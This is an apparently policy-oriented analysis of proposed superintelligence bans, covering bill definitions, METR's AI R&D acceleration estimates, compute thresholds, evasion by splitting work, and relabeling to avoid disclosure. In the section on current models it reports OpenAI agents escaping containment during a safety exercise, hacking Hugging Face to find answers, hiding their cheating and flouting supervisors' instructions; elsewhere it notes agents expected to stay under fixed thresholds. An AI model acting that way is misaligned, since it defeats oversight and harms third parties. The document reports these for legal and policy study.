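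- Its abilities "match or exceed" those of people in a broad range of mental tasks or fields, or it "can easily be modified" so that they do.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the first definition as covering a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. The summary sets a lower bar, because a system that only matches people also qualifies. That standard is closer to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence than to superintelligence, and some people think developers have already reached it. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from that month, points out that OpenAI's president had just declared an "AGI era".

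The new official vocabulary could also help a prosecutor here. In November the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, renamed its AI work "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* defines superintelligence as persistent, goal-directed agents that "exceed human experts along multiple dimensions" and may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain. This is narrower than the president's order, which uses the term for all AI, and it explicitly excludes spam filters. Under Hammond's definition, as under the bill's, a system can be a superintelligence while it is still worse than people at some things.

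Nvidia made the A800 by slowing the links on an existing chip. A developer might similarly switch off some of a model's abilities and sell it as something less than superintelligence. Because the definition includes the words "can easily be modified", the model would still be illegal if an engineer could easily restore those abilities.

The research accelerator is a borderline case under the first definition. AI research involves programming, mathematics, experimental design and writing, which a prosecutor would call a broad range of tasks and the company would call one occupation. The second definition is even harder to apply. A laboratory cannot safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so experts would have to infer it from smaller tests, and the company would hire its own experts to dispute their conclusions.

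An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, uses a stricter definition. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation, the bill defines artificial superintelligence by long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. A system that only matched human researchers would not qualify, so the definition probably would not cover the accelerator.

### The precursor traits

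The Sanders–Casar bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence if they have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
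- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of these traits. Deployment includes use inside a company as well as release to the public. This matters for the accelerator, which might be worth more to its developer than to any customer. If a law covered only what companies sell, the developer could keep the accelerator in-house and use it to build the next model. The bill also requires developers to submit plans before they start and to get final approval before a public release, according to Roll Call.

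The accelerator plainly has the first trait. Its name would have exempted it from a ban on anything called superintelligence, but it hurts the company here because "accelerator" is nearly the word in the bill. Changing the name again would not help. Because the trait is a "capacity", a company also could not escape by promising that customers would use the system only for chemistry.

"Automate" and "greatly accelerate" cover different situations. Suppose researchers spend four days of a ten-day project planning, coding and analysing, and the other six waiting for experiments to run. A system that did the four days' work instantly would automate everything the researchers did but make the project only about 1.7 times faster, because the experiments would still take six days. An assistant that replaced nobody could save more time by helping researchers choose better experiments and run fewer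 of them. A definition that used only one of these terms would miss some systems its drafters wanted to cover.

The bill also makes it harder to escape liability by disputing intent. The lawyers behind the 2002 torture memo could exploit a requirement of specific intent, but the criminal penalties in S. 5493 cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. An executive who had read an internal warning that the accelerator could automate AI research would gain little by saying the company only wanted to help scientists.

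People convicted under the bill could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolution. These penalties apply to anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the bans. The word "circumvent" is aimed at evasion, but it could be hard to apply. For example, when Nvidia slowed a chip until it fell under the export limit, that could be called either circumvention or compliance. If the new offence covered every such redesign, a company could never be sure that changing its product had made it legal, but if it covered none, "circumvent" would add little to "violate".

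### Have today's models already crossed the line?

The best evidence on the research trait comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

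The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

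Only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI counts towards the trait. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and Anthropic would be working at a pace of about 1.2 without it. If the pace rose only to 1.4, the lower figure, AI would have added about 0.3. A jury might call the first a great acceleration but hesitate over the second.

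Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a more impressive figure, an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The word "greatly" doesn't specify which measure to use, so each side in a trial would choose the one that suited it.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. Whether existing models have the trait therefore depends on whether automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it or only substantial parts. No model METR studied could automate all of it, but models have been able to automate substantial parts for some time.

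Replacing "greatly" with a number would help, but less than it seems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. Reasonable methods give estimates anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, yet under a statute with a threshold of 2, a difference of 0.03 could decide whether someone went to prison.

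The difference between the two versions is better evidence that people phrase an uncertain number differently once a threshold depends on it than that the company was being evasive. A private assessment that is less certain than the public one is a common sign of evasion, but here the public sentence matched the company's best estimate. In September, Dario Amodei also urged AI companies to slow down, warning that AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its own successors, which a company trying to hide the trend would be unlikely to do.

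Anthropic has also set its own early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR could not say for certain whether they had, even after reading a private version of the company's risk report and a good deal of other internal data.

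The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum, so a test may not distinguish a model slightly past a legal limit from one far past it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment. A regulator with legal powers could demand that evidence, but it would still have to rely on the same saturated tests.

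### Does the bill outlaw AI that people already use?

Schlangen argues that the bill would make the leading laboratories' current products illegal, relying mostly on its sponsors' words. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. The word "greatly" leaves room for argument about METR's figures, but Schlangen reads "automate" as applying without any such qualifier. He also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

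Events support him on at least two traits, the ability to hack computers and the ability to deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts an incident Sanders had cited, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. A prosecutor could show that these agents had both abilities without relying on speculation.

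The sponsors gave these abilities as the reason for the bill, so they would probably not mind if it covered existing models. The bill also pauses advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, and a pause is meant to affect what companies are already doing. The law already punishes people before any harm occurs in the case of nuclear weapons, and few people think a state should have to wait for an explosion. The comparison is fair only to someone who accepts that these systems are comparably dangerous, as some people who build them do. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supported the bill in a personal capacity, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe".

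Another defence in the Resistbot petition, credited to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Both points are reasonable and justify drawing the line early, but they don't show that the line in this bill is in the right place.

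The sponsors also seem to have planned something milder than destruction for systems that only have a dangerous capability. Under their summary, the new department would supervise the "destruction" of superintelligence but the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Removal might work for some capabilities, but removing a general model's ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because that ability is mostly skill at programming and analysis, which is what customers pay for.

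Schlangen's objection is strongest outside the leading laboratories. As Roll Call summarizes the list, it includes systems that deceive humans or modify their own functions. A poker program deceives people when it bluffs, and a spam filter modifies itself when it learns from messages its owner marks as junk. Courts usually try to avoid absurd results, so a judge could use the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence to narrow the list, though the phrase excludes little because almost any advance in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence. The ban on possession could also apply to someone who had only downloaded a capable model to a home computer.

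### Banning the research

A third approach is to forbid certain research regardless of how capable any system is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty of this kind in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

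The accelerator would conflict with this treaty because its purpose is to do the kind of research the treaty forbids. Nobody would have to measure whether it made progress 1.4 or 2 times faster. A company that wanted to continue would need to redescribe the research, which might not be difficult. A more efficient training method lowers electricity bills, but it also lets a company train a stronger model for the same money. Making a model more reliable can also make it better at long tasks. Japan described its whale hunt as research to keep it legal, and an AI company would have the opposite incentive, to describe its research as engineering or maintenance. Inspectors could borrow the court's method from the whaling case and compare the scale of the work with its stated purpose, instead of asking whether the company was sincere.

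A serious drawback of this approach is that it restricts people as well as machines. A mathematician working on paper might find a better training method, and the treaty's members would have to stop the work or keep it secret. This would affect universities as much as companies.

Casar has suggested a narrower ban on one activity, recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI" and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders, but that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

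A separate bill would therefore need its own definition. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks METR's findings make it more urgent to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. If the term covers only systems that build their successors without any human involvement, the accelerator is legal, since employees decide when to train each new model. Even if they approved every proposal within a minute, the company could still say that a person was in charge. If the term covers any AI that helps make better AI, it includes the programming assistants that most software companies now use. Drafters could require people to make the important decisions and understand the reasons for them, but somebody would then have to judge whether an employee had understood.

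Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes a British bill and the American one as attempts to ban superintelligent AI amid fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control.

### What a narrow or a broad definition costs

The same product gets different answers under these texts.

| Text | What someone would have to show | The research accelerator |
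|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | The AI would be vastly more capable than people | Probably allowed |
| S. 2938 | Superhuman performance and long-term autonomy | Probably not a superintelligence |
| S. 5493, main definition | It matches people across a broad range of tasks | Arguable |
| S. 5493, precursor trait | It can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Banned |
| Ban on fully autonomous self-improvement | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | Allowed while staff approve each model |
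| Draft treaty | The research advances towards superintelligence | Banned |

The texts that allow the accelerator are the same ones that would leave most of today's AI alone. Such a law is difficult to draft mainly because the dangerous system and the useful one may be the same model doing different jobs, so it is hard to describe one without describing the other. A narrow definition makes clear to companies what is illegal, but they can also use it to work out how to stay just outside the law. A broad definition is harder to evade but forbids things that nobody wanted to stop.

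Broad laws also let officials choose whom to prosecute. If every leading developer has a model that can hack computers or deceive people, all of them are arguably breaking such a law, and the government can charge the one it dislikes. This is a realistic concern in the United States, where the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. A threat of prosecution would have put far more pressure on the company. Selective enforcement can also damage the taboo, because people who believe that officials use the word "superintelligence" to punish opponents will be less inclined to think badly of a company accused of building one.

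A legislature could start with a broad ban and exempt harmless systems as researchers learn more about them. This suits people who think the mistakes allowed by a narrower ban could be irreversible. It requires a regulator that works quickly and companies that can survive the wait, and people would then look for loopholes in the exemptions. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion is similar in that it prohibits toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, which include research. But a law that allowed AI for "research" would exempt systems that speed up AI development.

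S. 2938 allows a more modest adjustment. With Congress's approval, the Energy Secretary could by rule replace the bill's definition of an "advanced" system, which uses a compute threshold and is separate from its definition of superintelligence. The export bureau repaired its chip limits in about a year because it could act alone, and a rule that needs a vote in Congress would probably take longer. But the vote would also make it harder for a friendly official to quietly loosen the definition.

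### Who would interpret the words

Under S. 5493, the Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor leading systems throughout their development and enforce the ban. A board of experts would advise it independently but could not overrule it. The department would be a cabinet-level agency, so the president would choose its head. The current president has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. His appointee might read every definition in the bill as narrowly as the words allowed, and a later president's appointee could read them broadly.

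In the United States, judges would have the final word on what the definition means. In 2024 the Supreme Court told them to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the enforcing agency. They can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a defence lawyer could argue that "greatly accelerate" is too vague. If the law survived, a jury would have to decide whether a particular model had the defined capacity, after hearing experts disagree about benchmarks. Convictions would be easier to defend if a department published detailed tests in advance, but developers would train their models with those tests in mind.

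S. 2938 leaves more of the decision to Congress. The bill, as reproduced on congress.wiki, would set up a testing programme to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. The programme would also prepare options for government oversight, including nationalization. Officials would send Congress evidence and recommendations, but developers would face no ban unless Congress passed another law.

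In Britain, a ban on superintelligence would be interpreted by the courts, which accepted the government's reading of the Refugee Convention in the Prague airport case. Judges may interpret a domestic statute more generously than a treaty, but that case gives drafters a reason to put the ban's purpose in its operative clauses and not just in its title.

The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would decide when scientists have reached a "broad consensus". Developers employ many of the relevant scientists, and one side could announce a consensus that the other denied. The draft treaty would need an international body to decide which research was forbidden, and member countries would have to accept its decisions against their own companies. A powerful member that disagreed might defend its own reading of the treaty for decades while remaining a party to it, as the United States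 did with tear gas.

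## Could superintelligence work be split into parts that are each allowed?

An AI developer could use fragmentation, as banks did with their loans under Basel I, by dividing its work between training runs, companies, countries or component systems so that each part is permitted. Whether this gets around a rule depends on what the rule adds together. A limit on each training run doesn't stop a developer from splitting the work into two runs, but a limit on everything a company trains covers both.

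Most existing AI rules count the arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Regulators can estimate this number from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, without waiting to see what the finished model can do. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at half their top 16-bit speed would take nearly eight months to perform 10^26 operations.

### What counts toward the total

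California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations but does not ban them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a developer that crosses only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, and one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have since followed California's approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

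Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The Act's preamble counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data toward this total. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more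 than a third of the computing that went into the original. Three companies that each added 30% of the original amount would nearly double the total without any of them passing the one-third mark.

Suppose a developer in California does two training runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each. Each run is under the state's limit, but their total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over it. The law adds them together only in some circumstances.

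| What happens in the second run | Total under SB 53 | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer continues training the first model | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The developer trains a separate model from scratch | 6 × 10^25 for each model | No |
| The developer trains a separate model on text the first one generated | Probably 6 × 10^25 for each, since the definition does not mention generated data | Probably not |
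| Another company continues training the first model | Depends on whether the total follows the model or the company | Unclear |

The law handles the first case well, because a developer cannot stop just short of the limit, call the model finished and resume training the next day. The second case is not necessarily a gap. Companies often train several models for ordinary reasons, and two models of this size are usually less capable than one model with twice the training. It becomes a gap if the company combines the two models in a single product that can do what the larger model would have done.

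To catch such splitting, a rule would have to add up all the training behind a product, or everything a developer does in a year. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* takes the second approach, based on spending. It covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing, job by job, so dividing a run in two would not change the company's total.

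Deciding what each job was for is then the difficulty, because a company also uses its chips to serve customers and do safety research. Dean and Larsen think that a determined company could defeat the basic version of their log, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

Even a correct total is useless if the developer's duties begin too late. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were running on two models still in internal testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident triggered none of SB 53's disclosure duties, and that OpenAI later asked California to cover models in training and evaluation. The law's author, Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under a ban with the same gap,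 a developer could keep a dangerous system "in testing" indefinitely.

### Dividing work between companies

SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the $500 million revenue test just by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that affiliates could include major investors. The law counts computing separately for each model, however.

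The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, makes the same choice. Its definition of an affiliate seems to contain a drafting error. It describes companies that control one another "through an intermediary", so read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly.

Legislators could fairly easily require affiliates to add up the computing they use on the same model, but this would not cover unrelated companies. One company might train a base model, sell it to a second for reinforcement learning, and leave a third to turn it into a product. To cover them, a rule would need to count all the computing used on the model, whichever company used it, and each company would have to pass on an honest figure. For models that anyone can download, thousands of people may modify their own copies,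 and the original developer has no way to keep count.

### Dividing work between countries

A government can count training done abroad if it controls access to its own market. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. But the EU can't use market access to regulate a model that a foreign developer keeps in-house to build its next one, the use that most worries supporters of a ban.

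*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would instead set worldwide limits. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 operations.

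Governments that distrust one another will not accept each other's totals, so the draft also limits chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top 16-bit speed, they would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. So the owner of one small cluster could do some training without the required approval, but not reach the prohibited scale quickly.

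Someone who controlled many clusters might combine them, so inspectors would have to count chips by owner as well as by building. The draft provides for locating existing chips and tracking new ones as they leave the factory, which would make it harder for one owner to amass clusters unnoticed.

Countries outside the treaty are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Their draft therefore relies on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a forbidden project. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

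### How a limit weakens when nobody evades it

Even a perfect count of computing would cover less each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less of it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year.

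| Time from now | Operations needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | Operations needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the faster rate, the computing needed for the same capability would drop below the EU's threshold after about 15 months and below the treaty's 10^24 limit after just over two and a half years. At the slower rate, these drops would take about two years and just over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. This is why their treaty restricts research as well as training.

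Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most advanced models available. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later confirmed that these totals included reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts, so these models already fall outside the law's definition of a "frontier model". Anthropic might still be a "frontier developer" because of another, larger model, but the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones.

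There is no sign of evasion here. Anthropic itself published the figure, and computing is so expensive that the company would have wanted to use less of it whatever California did.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it covered only "most" of the year's Claude models, so Anthropic's largest may well have used more compute. That is fair, and the treaty's limits are also much lower than California's. But some very capable models have already fallen below a threshold that legislators chose to identify the most capable ones.

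The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that "frontier model" stays in line with models at the frontier of AI development. That suits a law about disclosing what the newest systems can do. A ban on superintelligence would need a different standard, because a dangerous capability stays dangerous after the frontier has moved past it. To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to divide the limit by about six every year.

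Each reduction in the compute limit would bring more small developers under the rules. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the objection by Sacks, a former White House adviser, that a limit of 10^25 would burden these developers and help richer laboratories. Sacks said the limit was about 100 times below the compute used to train the leading models. Four days later, Kaplan wrote that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. On Kaplan's figures, the limit is less than ten times below the compute used for most of the company's 2026 models. Sacks exaggerated the gap for those models, but the objection will become stronger as the limit falls. Scher and colleagues warn that without limits on research, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments might be unable to monitor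 them.

A limit could instead apply to the result of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. More efficient methods improve that score, so using them would bring a developer closer to the limit. But the score doesn't include gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage, so a developer could stay within the limit and make most of its gains there. Kaplan favours shared measures but thinks a system based on loss would need additional safeguards.

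### When no single system qualifies

The company with the research accelerator could sell it as four separate tools, one for each stage from choosing experiments to interpreting results, and leave customers to connect them. A prosecutor using the Sanders–Casar bill would then have to show that one tool greatly accelerated AI research by itself, or charge the customer who combined the four.

Superintelligence work could end up split into permitted parts without anyone trying to avoid a law. In his 2019 work on "Comprehensive AI Services", Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many specialized services working together than from a single agent. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, develops this idea into the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". Its example is a financial report. One agent finds news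 and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third analyses trends. A coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to develop this way for economic reasons. The most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialized models and software to coordinate them. General ability could then build up gradually as the network gains new skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces better coordinating software. In either case, there might be no launch date and no single developer to regulate.

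Current laws handle this poorly because they usually regulate individual models. The federal discussion draft defines an AI model as a set of numerical values that make up "a particular mathematical function". Under that definition, four tools with different sets of values are four models, however closely they work together. Banning systems that operate with no human involvement would not help either, because a network could hire people for narrow tasks while choosing its own goals. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI.

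The hypothesis does not yet describe the most capable systems very well. Today's strongest AI systems are mostly general models, sometimes run as many copies. Splitting a system into components gets around a limit on models only if each component stays below the limit while the group exceeds it. The Hugging Face hack is not an example of this, because the agents all ran on the same two models, and a rule that covered those models would have covered every agent.

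One reply is to test the assembled system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether a group of agents routinely solves problems that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. Regulators could also watch for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. Testing works best when one company assembles the group and can submit it. If the agents belong to dozens of owners who have never met, it is unclear who should submit them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) similarly notes that safety checks may cover each agent without providing assurance about the whole system.

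Tomašev and colleagues compare such a group to a corporation, which the law can hold responsible as a single entity without working out which employee caused the harm. The comparison is useful where the agents share an operator. But a corporation has a registration, assets and directors, and a loose network of agents may have none of these unless the law requires them. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent have an identity tied to a legal owner, and that owners put up money they would lose if an agent misbehaved.

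The paper also predicts that advanced agents will learn to stay just under any fixed threshold, so it recommends keeping some thresholds secret, as financial auditors do. A secret threshold could reasonably be used to trigger an inspection but not to define a crime, because people must be able to find out what the law forbids.

### The bank deposit model

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and many customers have tried to avoid the report by making several smaller deposits. A bank must therefore treat separate transactions as one if it knows they are for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Splitting a transaction to avoid the report is also a crime, even if the money comes from a legal source.

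An AI law could copy both. A regulator could add together training runs that contribute to the same product within a set period, and legislators could make it an offence to divide a project in order to stay below a limit. The offence would cover kinds of splitting the drafters had not foreseen.

The law against splitting up deposits shows the risk of relying on purpose alone. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who had bought several cashier's checks to pay a casino debt, because the government had not proved he knew that splitting the payment was illegal. Congress then had to rewrite it. Tax officials later used the law to seize money from small businesses that had earned their cash legally, until Congress restricted the practice in 2019. Many training runs just below a limit would be weaker evidence of a crime than many deposits of $9,900,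 because developers routinely run small experiments before a large one.

Banks also do the counting for the government, and they usually gain little from a customer's trick. Cloud companies could do the same for developers that rent their chips. But some of the largest developers own their data centres, so they would be counting their own use against the limit.

### Where splitting would cost too much

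Splitting a training run is usually unattractive. The chips have to exchange data constantly, so spreading a run over distant sites slows it down. Training two separate models duplicates work, because each has to learn many of the same basics. A developer that wants twice as much computing as a limit allows can instead wait. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the developer can get the same capability within the limit in less than five months. Waiting helps less under the treaty, where a project might need a hundred times the permitted amount, but splitting that project would require a hundred parts.

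A developer that divided the work between unrelated companies would have to share the finished model, often its most valuable secret, with firms that might copy it or report the project. Moving part of the work abroad may require new data centres and permission to export chips. Few developers would do either to avoid publishing an SB 53 report. A ban would give them much more reason to try, although the prospect of prison would also make it harder to find partners.

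Dividing a finished product into components may save money, though every handover between agents is a chance for error. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 60% of the time. Many businesses will still connect specialized agents for ordinary commercial reasons, so the division alone will be weak evidence that a developer is trying to avoid a ban.

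## What would relabeling do to public knowledge of AI capabilities?

Outsiders learn much of what they know about advanced AI models from reports that developers publish because a model falls into a particular category. Under California's SB 53, for instance, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new "frontier model", which the law defines by training compute. Other reporting duties apply when a company makes a "public release" or itself finds that a model poses a "high" risk. If a developer can put the model in a different category, it may not have to publish a report, even though the model can do the same things.

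The company with the research accelerator could keep the system in-house and call it a productivity tool. Its engineers would still know what it could do, but legislators and independent researchers would not, and would have nothing to compare the next model with. More knowledge could be lost where a company's duties depend on test results. A company that must add expensive safeguards once a model scores "high" has a reason to run fewer or easier tests, and then even its own staff may not know what the model can do.

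Reporting rules need categories because developers produce many intermediate versions of a model, and full safety reports on all of them would make the few that matter hard to find. A company may therefore have a good reason for saying that a particular version doesn't need a report yet.

### Was Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental"?

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use its Gemini 2.5 Pro model for free, but did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that there was no card because Google considered the release "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Doshi added that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into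 production.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken promises it made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. The 2023 pledge covered significant public releases, so it mattered whether an experimental release counted as one. Google published a six-page card later in April. According to Fortune, Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a longer technical report with the final version. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI, called the card "meager". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that August accusing Google DeepMind of violating the 2024 commitments.

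The "experimental" label was a poor reason to withhold safety information from the people using the model, though it may have accurately described how finished the model was. Google had called earlier Gemini models "experimental" too, so it did not invent the category to avoid this report, and a card for an unfinished model might be out of date by the time the finished one appears. But Doshi described experimental releases as limited, and Google had already opened this one to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

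The public got the card a few weeks late, which is much better than never getting it. But developers often replace a leading model within months, so a delay of a few weeks can take up much of the time when a safety report is useful.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This turned voluntary promises into legal duties. A dispute over one of those promises began within weeks.

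In February OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The framework required such models to have safeguards meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model lacked this autonomy (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

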